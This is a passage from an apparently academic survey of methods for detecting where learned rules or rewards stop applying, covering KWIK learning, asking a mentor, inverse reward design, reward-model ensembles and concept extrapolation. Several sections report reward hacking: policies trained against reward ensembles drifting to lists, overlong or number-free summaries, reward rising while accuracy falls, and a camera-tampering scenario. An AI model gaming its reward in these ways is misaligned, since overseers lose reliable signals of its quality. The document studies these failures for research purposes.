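1. Start with V, the rules in H that fit the training data.
2. For each new case x, compute h(x) for every rule in V. If all the values are the same, predict that value.
3. Otherwise output ⊥, receive the label y, and delete every rule with h(x) ≠ y.

The labels come from h*, so the learner never deletes h*. When all the rules in V agree, they agree with h*, so the prediction is correct. When the learner outputs ⊥, at least two rules in V give different values. The label can match only one of these values, so the learner deletes at least one rule. V starts with at most |H| rules and always keeps h*, so the learner can output ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times.

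Suppose every training photograph shows either a Soviet tank in sunshine on grass or an American tank under clouds in mud. H contains three rules for sorting the photographs, one by tank type, one by light and one by ground, and all three fit the data.

| New picture | Type rule | Light rule | Ground rule | Output | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunny, grass | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet | No question |
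| American tank, sunny, mud | American | Soviet | American | ⊥ | The user answers "American", and the light rule goes |
| American tank, cloudy, grass | American | (deleted) | Soviet | ⊥ | The user answers "American", and the ground rule goes |
| Soviet tank, cloudy, mud | Soviet | (deleted) | (deleted) | Soviet | No question |

The learner asks two questions, the most it could need to choose among three rules, and then correctly labels the kind of picture that was missing from its data. If the user had wanted to sort photographs by brightness, the same procedure would have kept the light rule instead.

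Avoiding every error can take many questions. Suppose there are 1,000 unusual vehicles, and H contains the rule "none of these is Soviet" and, for each vehicle, the rule "only this one is Soviet". If none is Soviet, each answer removes only one rule, so the learner asks 1,000 questions. Another learner could predict each label by majority vote of its remaining rules and then hear the correct label. With any set of 1,001 rules, it would make at most nine mistakes, because each mistake would remove at least half of the remaining rules. Asking 1,000 questions is worthwhile only if one of those nine mistakes could be disastrous. According to Taylor and colleagues, efficient KWIK algorithms also exist only for simple sets of rules, such as small finite sets or linear rules with few dimensions.

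### Active learning, conformal prediction and conservative concepts

A KWIK learner waits for ambiguous cases to arrive, whereas an active learner chooses or constructs them. In the tank example, an active learner could show the user an American tank in sunshine on grass, and a single answer would eliminate both wrong rules. With 1,000 rules that differ only in brightness threshold, ten well-chosen questions are enough to find the right one. In some versions of active learning, the user can also supply counterexamples to a proposed rule, which sometimes speeds up learning exponentially.

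Taylor and colleagues explain that active learning usually needs either a very simple set of rules or the assumption that later cases come from a distribution the learner could sample in training. That assumption fails if the Soviets find out about the system and disguise their tanks as American ones.

Active learners may also ask about the wrong thing. A learner that considered only rules about brightness might show the user meaningless grey images to find the threshold. The user would see no tank in them and answer "not Soviet" each time, so the learner would conclude that only very bright pictures show Soviet tanks. It would have adjusted its threshold without discovering that a different rule also fits the data.

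Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one. In a simple form, engineers set aside 99 labelled examples and compute a score for each,

sᵢ = 1 − p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. They take the 95th smallest score as a threshold q. For a new case x, the system returns every label y with 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q. The method assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 95%. An ambiguous case will often get a set with several labels.

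But if all 99 examples come from the two days in the tank story, a classifier that relies on brightness labels them all correctly with high confidence, and q is close to 0. An American tank in sunshine then gets the single label "Soviet". The theorem assumes that the new picture is exchangeable with the old ones, and this one is not. Even when the assumption holds, a 5% error rate allows about 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, and Taylor and colleagues want methods for settings where one error may be too many.

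"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" lists "conservative concepts" as a separate research topic, which aims to train classifiers whose concepts exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases. A simple method would be to count a picture as an American tank only if every rule in V, the set of surviving rules, classifies it as one. An American tank in sunshine would then fall outside the concept, and the learner would not need to ask about it. An AI that acted only on clear instances could avoid many ambiguities it could not resolve, provided that leaving a case out does no harm. A care-home robot that helped residents up only on typical mornings might respect an unusual refusal, but it would also fail to help residents out of bed during a fire.

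### Asking a mentor before a catastrophe

Most learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from any mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop that assumption. At each of T steps, their agent sees an input xₜ, a list of n numbers, and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. Let μₜ(x, y) be the probability that action y avoids catastrophe at that step, if none has happened before. The agent never sees these probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps minus its own:

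R_T = ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ),

where πᵐ is the mentor's policy and yₜ is the action taken. The goal is for both the regret and the fraction of steps with a question to approach 0 as T grows.

In general, no algorithm can achieve this. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. The wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section, falling to zero at its edges. An agent that takes a million steps and asks only 100 questions has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. It will choose wrongly about 495,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million, compared with 100% for the mentor. The general theorem is that if an algorithm asks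 on a vanishing fraction of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1.

The positive result needs further assumptions. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and this class must be simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. One way to meet this condition is for the class to have finite VC dimension, the largest number of cases on which its policies can produce every possible pattern of answers, and for the inputs not to be too concentrated in one region. The mentor's policy must also satisfy "local generalization":

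|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Using the mentor's action for situation x′ in a similar situation x adds little risk. Plaut and his co-authors concede that this can fail when the situation is described crudely. If the risk of cancer jumped once a spot on an X-ray exceeded 3 mm, the agent's measure of distance would need to place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart.

The algorithm combines an ordinary online learner with a check for unfamiliar cases. When the learner proposes an action, the agent finds the nearest earlier case in which the mentor demonstrated that action. If that case is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor for help; otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the learner up to date. By local generalization, a wrong action near an earlier example adds a risk of at most Lε. The online learner limits the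 number of wrong actions, so the total damage is at most Lε times that limit.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where actions affect which situations come next and some situations are inescapable. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and another to a reward of 0 forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. No agent can solve this alone, but a mentor can show it the right action. Regret here is the total reward the mentor would earn acting on its own minus the total the agent earns, so it keeps growing if the agent gets trapped.

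With everything except T held fixed, the bounds grow as follows:

| | Regret | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024: chance of catastrophe | T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · log T |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025: total reward | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · log T | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

The regret in the first row goes to 0. In the second row, total regret grows, but regret per step goes to 0. But progress is very slow when a situation has many dimensions. Leaving out constant factors, the 2025 bound allows questions on about 3% of a million steps if n = 1, 53% if n = 10 and 93% if n = 100. With n = 10, it would take 10⁴⁴ steps to bring the rate down to 1%. According to the 2025 paper, the bounds are barely sublinear for large n and the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Starting from existing data instead of from nothing could improve the bounds considerably.

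Plaut also describes a 2026 result with Sarah Liaw for agents that have no mentor. At each step the agent follows either its trained policy or a safe fallback that always earns a reward of 0. The trained policy may earn arbitrarily negative rewards far from the training data, but its reward cannot change suddenly between similar situations. The agent tries its policy close to familiar situations, stops where the rewards are bad, and never explores beyond a safe radius. Its regret per step goes to 0 if the situations are independent draws from one distribution.

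### What the experiments measured

The experiments use much simpler methods than the theorems. In CoinRun, the training levels fit two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the wall, but the agent has only one policy, so its output probabilities do not compare the two goals. This may help explain why asking for help when those probabilities were low worked poorly in the first study. The expert was another agent, trained on levels with the coin in various places, so every question had an answer.

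In a 2025 study, Plaut and two colleagues gave 15 language models multiple-choice questions from five data sets. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to the letter it chose. Chat models were poorly calibrated, so answers given with 90% confidence, for example, were not correct 90% of the time. More capable models were no better calibrated. Yet answers with higher probabilities were more often correct, and this link was stronger in more capable models. A developer could therefore use the probabilities to decide when a model should abstain. But every question had one objectively correct answer, so the study doesn't show whether a low probability would also indicate that a question has no such answer.

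The 2025 experiment on prompting language models to quit risky tasks came closer to real decisions. A shorter prompt that only mentioned the option to quit raised average safety by 0.17 points, less than half as much as a detailed prompt. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness, but not whether people's values settled what to do.

### When the true rule is missing

The KWIK proof holds only if h* is in H. Suppose the user of the tank classifier cares about who is driving the tank. In the table above, only the type rule survives, so the learner will output "Soviet" without asking every time it sees a captured Soviet tank with an American crew. It gets evidence that its hypotheses were inadequate only if the user notices the error and corrects it, which eliminates the last rule.

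Adding more rules to H makes this less likely but makes the learner ask more often. If H contained every possible rule, the rules that fit the data would disagree about every unseen case, and the learner would have to ask about each one. The impossibility theorem for asking a mentor depends on the same difficulty, since its 10,000 sections allow every combination of safe actions.

Some variants make weaker assumptions. "Agnostic" KWIK learning tolerates some cases in which no rule is exactly right, but Taylor and colleagues report that even for linear rules, the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If that number doubled with each dimension, 30 dimensions would require about a billion labels. Ensembles of reward models look for disagreement among a few trained networks, with no guarantee that any of them is right. Paul Christiano has discussed a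 system that replaces the separate rules with one joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. It might need only a "grain of truth", meaning that its starting mixture includes a good distribution, but computing with the full distribution would be intractable.

A very capable AI might think of the right hypotheses on its own. An agent able to do scientific research would presumably consider both the coin and the wall as possible goals, and try each or ask someone. This is a good reply to the CoinRun example, where the designers know which goal they meant. It helps less when the person the AI asks doesn't know the answer either.

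### When the person asked has no answer

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses a similar problem. It assumes that developers can train an agent on levels where the true goal and its rivals lead to different behaviour, and that the reward on those levels reliably favours the true goal. It acknowledges that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases, and suggests that future methods treat the true goal as underspecified there.

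Consider again the care-home resident with dementia, who today refuses to get up despite her earlier written instruction. One rule in V is "follow her present wish" and the other is "follow her written instruction". Both fit all the recorded mornings, when she never refused to get up, and they disagree now. If the robot can tell a refusal from a "no" to marmalade, it outputs ⊥ in a case where the distance detector raised no alarm. It asks a carer, who replies: "There is no answer." The KWIK procedure does not provide for that reply, and the robot's designers have several ways to handle it:

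- The robot can ignore the reply. Both rules remain, so it asks again on every morning when she refuses. With two rules the bound was one question, but now there is no bound. She also stays in bed while it waits, as one of the two disputed rules requires.
- The robot can treat the reply as a label. Neither rule predicted it, so the robot deletes both and can no longer handle even an ordinary morning.
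- The robot can insist on a choice. If the carer reluctantly says "get her up", the robot deletes the rule about present wishes. From then on its remaining rule faces no disagreement, and it lifts her over her protests without asking.

Requiring a choice makes underdefined cases hardest to detect, because the learner then cannot tell them from settled ones.

The theorems on asking for help build in this choice. The mentor has a fixed policy that gives one action for every state, and the agent's regret is how far its performance falls short of that policy's. If the mentor flipped a coin once and stuck to the result, an agent that copied the result would have no regret. If the mentor's answer depended on the order of questions, as in the 1950 survey about journalists, the agent would have no fixed policy over the cases themselves to learn.

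This is less of a defect if the only goal is to avoid catastrophe. The mentor only needs to know which action is safe, not which option is better. A carer might show the robot how to wait beside the bed and call the family, and the robot could learn to do that in similar cases. But the mentor has to recognise that the case is underdefined, and a safe action has to exist. Neither Buchanan nor Lincoln had a safe action when the southern states seceded. The robot would also learn that the carer's stopgap is the right action, without learning that anyone had doubts about it.

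The learner may never refer some underdefined cases, such as that of the contented servants, to a mentor, because they are acceptable under every rule in V. The KWIK guarantee doesn't help here, because there is no correct label for the prediction to match.

### Adding a third label

An obvious repair is to allow "no answer" as a label, written ∅. The learner outputs ∅ when it predicts that the person's values do not settle the case, and ⊥ when it does not yet know the label.

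The proof then works as before. The true rule h* returns ∅ for underdefined cases, so the learner never deletes it and still asks at most |H| − 1 questions. When the carer says that there is no answer, the robot deletes the rules that pick an option and keeps a rule such as "no answer if her present refusal conflicts with an earlier instruction". The next time she refuses, it outputs ∅ without asking. It has correctly recognised the case, but it still needs a policy for what to do.

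However, H must now contain a rule with the correct boundary of the defined range. Suppose the designers start with three ordinary rules and consider 1,000 possible boundaries for each. H then contains 3,000 rules, and the maximum number of questions rises from 2 to 2,999. If the designers allow any set of unseen cases to be underdefined, then for every new case one surviving rule returns ∅ and another returns an ordinary label, so the learner has to ask about every new case. For the learner to generalise at all, the designers must rule out most boundaries beforehand, which requires some knowledge of where people's values stop determining an answer.

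Existing training data can also lead a learner to reject the correct rule before it meets a new case. When a person had no answer but had to click on A or B, the data record a choice where the correct rule returns ∅, so a learner that takes the data at face value rejects that rule. Developers could collect new comparisons with a third button, but people would have to press it exactly when their values give no answer, and not merely because a question is unpleasant or they lack facts.

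Another possibility is to keep two labels and let the rules return probabilities, with 0.5 meaning "no answer". KWIK learning can handle such rules if one of them is well calibrated. But 0.5 could also mean disagreement or indifference, as with pooled choices in a reward model.

In some cases, there may be no fact about whether the third label applies. The woman choosing between nursing and the cello would accept nursing at $90,000, but at $85,000 she may be unsure whether she has a preference. A fourth label for such cases would only create new borderline cases between the third and the fourth. In practice, developers could label every borderline case ∅, though this would produce some false alarms about choices that she could have made.

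## Can a learned reward signal show where it stops applying?

The learner in the tank example has a list of competing rules and can check whether they agree. A trained reward model has no such list, so its high score for the contented servants looks the same as its high score for a good summary of an article. Researchers have tried to recover the missing information about uncertainty, mostly by replacing the single reward with a set of rewards and looking for situations where they differ.

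### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) begins with a reward that an engineer, Alice, writes by hand. She wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to avoid grass where it can. She expects only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward for those and tests it on maps that contain nothing else. Later the robot comes to lava. Her reward includes no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive straight through.

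Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, to be read in the light of the maps she had in mind. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour on those maps. Let φ(ξ) be a list of feature counts for a route ξ, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and let w be a list of weights, so that the route's reward is w·φ(ξ). Alice wrote the weights w̃, and the weights she really cares about are w*. If φ̃ is the average feature count of a robot that follows w̃ on the training map M̃, then

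P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the robot's prior belief, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, using the feature counts each would have produced.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over 10 dirt cells and one over 6 grass cells. Alice could have written either of two rewards, one that favors the dirt route and one that favors the grass route, and she wrote the first. The robot is given that the penalty for a dirt cell is 1, but not whether the penalty for a grass cell is 3 or 1, and β is 0.5.

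- If grass costs 3, the routes are worth −10 and −18. Alice would then write the dirt reward with probability e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁹), or 0.98.
- If grass costs 1, the routes are worth −10 and −6, and the probability is e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻³), or 0.12.

With equal priors, the robot now assigns 89% probability to a grass penalty of 3. It has learned nothing about lava, because neither route crosses any. The weight on lava is multiplied by zero for both routes, so Alice's choice is equally probable whatever that weight is. If the robot initially assigned a probability of one third to each of the lava weights −10, 0 and +10, those probabilities are unchanged.

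On the new map, the direct route crosses 4 dirt cells and 2 lava cells, and a detour crosses 10 dirt cells.

| | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | −24 | −4 | 16 | −4 | −24 |
| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The robot takes the detour around the lava if it maximises the worst-case reward across the candidate reward functions, but it drives into the lava if it maximises the average, because averaging discards the method's uncertainty about which reward function is correct.

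Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. Robots that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In another version, two sensors always agreed in training, but afterwards one read some cells as the target and the other read them as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. This is the same kind of conflict as the customer who smiles without clicking, and the method handles it without anyone pointing it out.

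In the harder tests, the robot had 50 raw measurements per cell and no feature for lava. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward was a direct function of the measurements. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. In that case, the robot had to find a linear reward on the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned on the sorted cells, and work out how uncertain that reward was.

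Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards are meaningful only relative to each other. If the designers set the value of staying put to zero under every candidate reward, the robot will move only when moving is better under all of them. With another reference point, it may behave quite differently. In these tests the best reference point was the robot's average behaviour in training, probably because the new maps resembled the training maps.

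The robot would avoid a pot of gold as firmly as it avoids lava if it had seen neither before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer, Alice, to be necessary. One question is enough for lava, since she would answer at once. Teddy bears made from brain tissue would produce the same wide spread of possible weights, but Alice would have no answer. The model also assumes that one true set of weights, w*, exists. The set of possible rewards resembles the set of scoring functions that can represent an incomplete preference, but here its spread measures what the robot does not know about Alice.

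### When no available reward explains the person

The method also fails if the true reward lies outside the set the robot considers. The "knows what it knows" learner has the same weakness, and it detects the problem only when a correction eliminates its last rule. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a more gradual warning.

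Their robot assumes that a person's actions roughly minimise some cost C_θ, where θ is a list of weights on features the robot knows about:

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β C_θ(u)).

Here u is the person's action, and β again measures how well the person acts on what they want. At β = 0 they act at random, and as β grows their actions get closer to perfect. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues let the robot estimate it together with θ. If some θ makes the person's actions look sensible, the estimate of β is high. If the person keeps pushing the robot's arm away from their body, and the robot has no feature for that distance, the pushes look random under every θ and the estimate of β falls.

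When a person corrects a moving arm, the robot has little time to compute, so it uses a shortcut:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

In this formula, u is the push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the penalty on effort. If k = 7, λ = 1, ‖u‖² = 5 and ‖u*‖² = 4, then β̂ = 3.5, and the person was probably trying to change the known features. If ‖u*‖² is 0.5 instead, then β̂ = 0.78, and most of her effort went into something the robot does not represent.

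The robot converts β̂ into a weight p between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that its features explain the push, and updates

θ̂′ = θ̂ − α p (Φ_D − Φ_R),

where Φ_R and Φ_D are the features of its planned path before and after the push, and α is the step size. With p = 1 it learns at the ordinary rate, and with p = 0 it learns nothing from the correction. The designers could also have it stop and ask when β is low for every θ.

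In the user study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle. Each person used both the new method and a fixed β. The robot had a feature for the mistake in only two of the four tasks. The new method brought the robot significantly closer to the desired path when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when it was present. Participants also reported less need to undo things the robot had wrongly learned with the new method. They did not find that the robot completed the task or understood them better, which is reasonable, since a robot that ignores a correction still has not learned what the person wants.

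In an experiment with full demonstrations, the warning worked from one starting position but sometimes failed from another. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table, past a laptop, while trying to keep the cup away from their bodies. The robot's model included only efficiency, the table and the laptop, and its estimate of β was correctly low. From a different starting position, some of the routes that avoided the person also avoided the laptop by chance. The robot concluded from such a route, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation. The more hypotheses a robot has, the more likely it is that one of them fits a given input by accident, and only more varied input can rule that one out.

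Everyone in the user study had a definite goal, because the experimenters had shown them the path to teach. A person with no settled preference might push the cup up one day and down the next, which would also lower β. But β would fall too if she were clumsy or if the robot's model of human error were wrong, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a wrong error model from a missing feature. So a low β could be a sign of an underdefined situation, but the robot could not tell this apart from several more ordinary problems. The estimate also requires a person to act first, so an AI deciding whether to create a race of contented servants would have no corrections to learn from until it had made them.

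### Ensembles of reward models

With language models, developers more often train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat a difference between their scores as a warning. But the scores can differ even when the models agree about every comparison. The formula that links scores to choices depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to all of a model's scores for a given question changes none of its predictions. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented such offsets by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

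Researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times on human judgements, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. On new comparisons like those in training, the 25 were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 candidate summaries or replies, they ranked different ones first more than half the time. As a language model learned to score well with one of the reward models, its outputs moved away from the training data, and the reward models disagreed more.

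Disagreement among reward models is therefore somewhat informative, and acting on it improves results. When the largest reward models chose among candidate summaries, a single model's choices beat the original language model's summaries in 85.3% of cases, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. A still larger reward model trained on the same human judgements judged these comparisons, so the absolute figures may be too high.

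Pretraining reward models separately helps because pretraining largely determines the features that fine-tuning uses to build a score. Two reward models that inherit the same features are likely to make the same mistakes. When one reward model was used to choose outputs, other models that shared its pretraining also overrated the outputs it chose.

Even when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately, they shared some errors. About 8% of the replies in the human data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's replies were lists. Summaries became twice as long, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors. In each case every member rewarded the change, so the ensemble gave no warning. Eisenstein and colleagues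 explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Errors that all the judges share

Adding more judges may not solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose three judges each give a reply 7 points. The reply might deserve 7, or it might deserve 3 and each judge has overrated it by 4. The scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic computed from them is also the same. Detecting a shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the panel.

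How much the extra judges contribute depends on the average correlation ρ between their errors. If J judges have errors of equal variance, their average is as accurate as that of

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In an audit of real reward models, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. That may be too pessimistic. The audit measured errors against another learned judge, and Afrin and Shihab show that mistakes by this outside judge look exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. When they compared two outside judges, the rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests. An outside check is hardest to find where no answer key exists, and questions of value are mostly of that kind.

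Mixing model families isn't enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four models from different families as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept rising.

There are alternatives to ensembles that know more about distance from the data. One of them, a Bayesian linear head, turns each output into a list of features z and computes the uncertainty

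u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected outputs, and λ sets the strength of the prior. Take a single feature with λ = 1. If the two outputs differed by 1 on this feature in 10,000 comparisons, then H = 10,001 and a new output with z = 1 has an uncertainty of 0.01. If they never differed on it, the uncertainty is 1, exactly as it was before training. This is the lava result again, now for a reward model that can score text. It has the same limit too, because the calculation cannot register a feature that z does not contain.

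*RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compared this method with two kinds of ensemble and a fourth method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Bayesian head came first in most settings. The size of the underlying model, and whether it had already been trained as a reward model, mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They did not test whether these estimates stay reliable when a language model trains against them. Their main test also used pairs of replies with one correct choice, so a method could do well on it and still assign high confidence to answers to questions that people cannot answer.

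### A spread of scores instead of one

The methods so far measure how little a model knows. A different approach trains the model to predict how much people's judgements vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, start from what they call hidden context, meaning anything that influenced the people who judged the examples but that the model cannot see. It could be a difference in taste, or in the instructions they were given. An ordinary reward model averages over it. Distributional preference learning returns a range of scores for each option, in one version a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the scores follow independent bell curves,

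P(a person picks A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Suppose A leads B by 1 point on average. If both standard deviations are 0.5, 92% of people pick A, and if both are 3, only 59% do. A developer can look for wide ranges to find hidden context, or prefer options that score acceptably even at the low end of the range. The method's developers leave open under what conditions it estimates the ranges accurately.

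A wide range could mean that people disagree or that each of them has no answer. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people are choosing between nursing and the cello. Everyone in the first group is sure of their answer. Half would take the nursing job at any salary above $40,000, and the other half only above $90,000. Everyone in the second group is like the woman in the original example. They refuse below $40,000, accept above $90,000, and pick at random in between if someone makes them choose. Between those salaries, half of each group chooses nursing. The pooled choices are the same, so any method that learns from them will return the same range for both groups.

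Asking each person twice would help, because everyone in the first group would repeat their answer, while about half of the second group would change theirs. This requires records of who gave which answer, which many comparison data sets may not keep. It also assumes that people without an answer choose at random each time. They might instead repeat an answer they remember, or the wording might push them the same way both times. In the 1950 survey about communist journalists, a respondent who heard the questions twice in the same order might well have given the same answer twice.

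Some recent work separates the model's ignorance from the variation among people. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, explains that a learned spread captures randomness in the data, while Bayesian reward models capture the model's lack of knowledge and are generally more robust on unfamiliar inputs. It recommends keeping a language model closer to its original behaviour when the reward model is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) computes both quantities, one from disagreement among several networks and the other from several people's ratings of the same action, and lowers the action's value accordingly. This should make a system more careful about disputed actions. However, the method assumes that uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be, and the lists and overlong summaries are counterexamples, at least for disagreement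 among networks. The variation in people's ratings, like a learned spread, also combines firm disagreement with the lack of an answer.

### Rewards that differ on purpose

The members of an ordinary ensemble disagree only by luck. Armstrong's proposal, concept extrapolation, is to look for disagreement deliberately, so that the system finds out about model splintering before it has to act. As an algorithm, it works roughly like this:

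1. Train a reward that fits the labelled examples.
2. Collect new situations without labels.
3. Train further rewards that fit the labelled examples equally well but differ from the first on the new situations.
4. Flag a situation when these rewards differ about it, and then ask a person or choose an action that does well under all of them.

For two rewards R₁ and R₂, a simple version of step 3 minimises

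L(R₁) + L(R₂) − λ D(R₁, R₂),

where L is the error on the labelled examples, D is the average difference on the unlabelled ones and λ is a small positive number. Suppose the service robot has 100 labelled encounters in which smiles and clicks always agreed, and then observes 100 more without labels, in which 10 customers smile and do not click. Two copies of "reward clicks" have no error on the labelled encounters and a difference of 0 on the rest. "Reward clicks" and "reward smiles" also have no error, but differ by 0.1, so the algorithm prefers that pair. It has found the splintering without a single new label. The robot can then try to please customers so that they both smile and click, and treat the 10 others as open questions.

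The unlabelled situations are important because only they show which of the features that fit the labels ever differ from one another. If λ is too large, the algorithm would also accept rewards that fit the labels badly, merely because they differ.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent based on this idea on the video game in which an agent runs past the coin to the right-hand wall. They report that their agent solves the problem, and conclude that an agent can extend an underdefined goal correctly to new situations. They describe the game as a simplified example, and it is an easy one because only two goals seriously compete and the designers know that they meant the coin. An agent that simply runs right will also pick up any coin in its path, so a success rate in this game has to be compared with that agent's.

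Concept extrapolation suits the case of the contented servants better than the other methods do, because the problem there was a confident score with no competing interpretation. If the unlabelled material included stories about such beings, the algorithm would look for that interpretation. It would then flag the servants, along with every customer who smiled but forgot to click. A flag shows that the training examples leave the answer open, but not whether a person could supply one.

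### Gaps in written specifications

Developers of language models also write long documents, called model specifications, that describe how a model should behave and which principles it should follow. Like a reward, a specification can fail to cover a situation. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for such gaps by comparing the behavior of different models. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to put one value before another, such as honesty before kindness, and collected responses from twelve leading language models. Models that follow the same specification should act alike in the cases it settles, so where they act differently, the text may be unclear.

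Scenarios with high disagreement had 5 to 13 times the rate of specification violations. The researchers traced the problems to contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and guidance too coarse to distinguish a better response from a worse one. They recommend that developers use high-disagreement scenarios to decide which passages to clarify.

The ratio does not measure how often disagreement marked a real gap. If models violated the specification in 2% of the other scenarios, they violated it in 10% to 26% of the disputed ones. If the rate in the other scenarios was 7%, the range for the disputed ones was 35% to 91%. Violations also differ from gaps, because a model can break a clear rule, and there is no rule to break where the specification doesn't cover a subject. Part of the disagreement came from differences between the models, since model families consistently favoured different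 values.

Agreement is even weaker evidence, because language models learn from much the same text and may fill a gap in the same way, in which case the comparison would miss it. Even a gap that the method correctly finds may exist only in the document. A developer whose specification fails to rank honesty and kindness in some case may know very well which should come first and not have written it down, whereas nobody had decided the question of secession that the Constitution left open.

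## Does knowing when to stop already require knowing what people value?

A system that compares different rules or rewards fitting the same examples will find many differences, most of them trivial. The service robot's happy customers smiled, but perhaps they also all came on weekdays and none wore a green hat. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a system that learns from examples of happy people, labelled good, and of pointless suffering, labelled bad. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and cheap animatronic dolls would satisfy it. To prevent this, the system has to ask its operators about every feature that did not vary across its examples. It could spend the first week asking about wind patterns and the second asking about elevation, and the programmers could lose interest before it asks whether the human-shaped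 things need brains.

The examples don't show that brains matter more than altitude, though people find it obvious. If the examples left 1,000 features untested and the system asked about ten a day in random order, it would take about 50 days on average to ask about brains. To ask sooner, it would need some information about which features matter to people. A detector that flags only the differences that matter needs the same information. In 2022, Alex Flint, Adam Shimi and Robert Miles argued that a system can't know when to stop extending a human concept unless it already understands human values.

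### Getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge is the research problem of how to make a trained model truthfully report what it has worked out about the world, including things people cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI operates many actuators to protect a diamond. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. Depending on the plan, the footage may show a diamond because the diamond is safe, or because a thief has left a fake or tampered with the camera.

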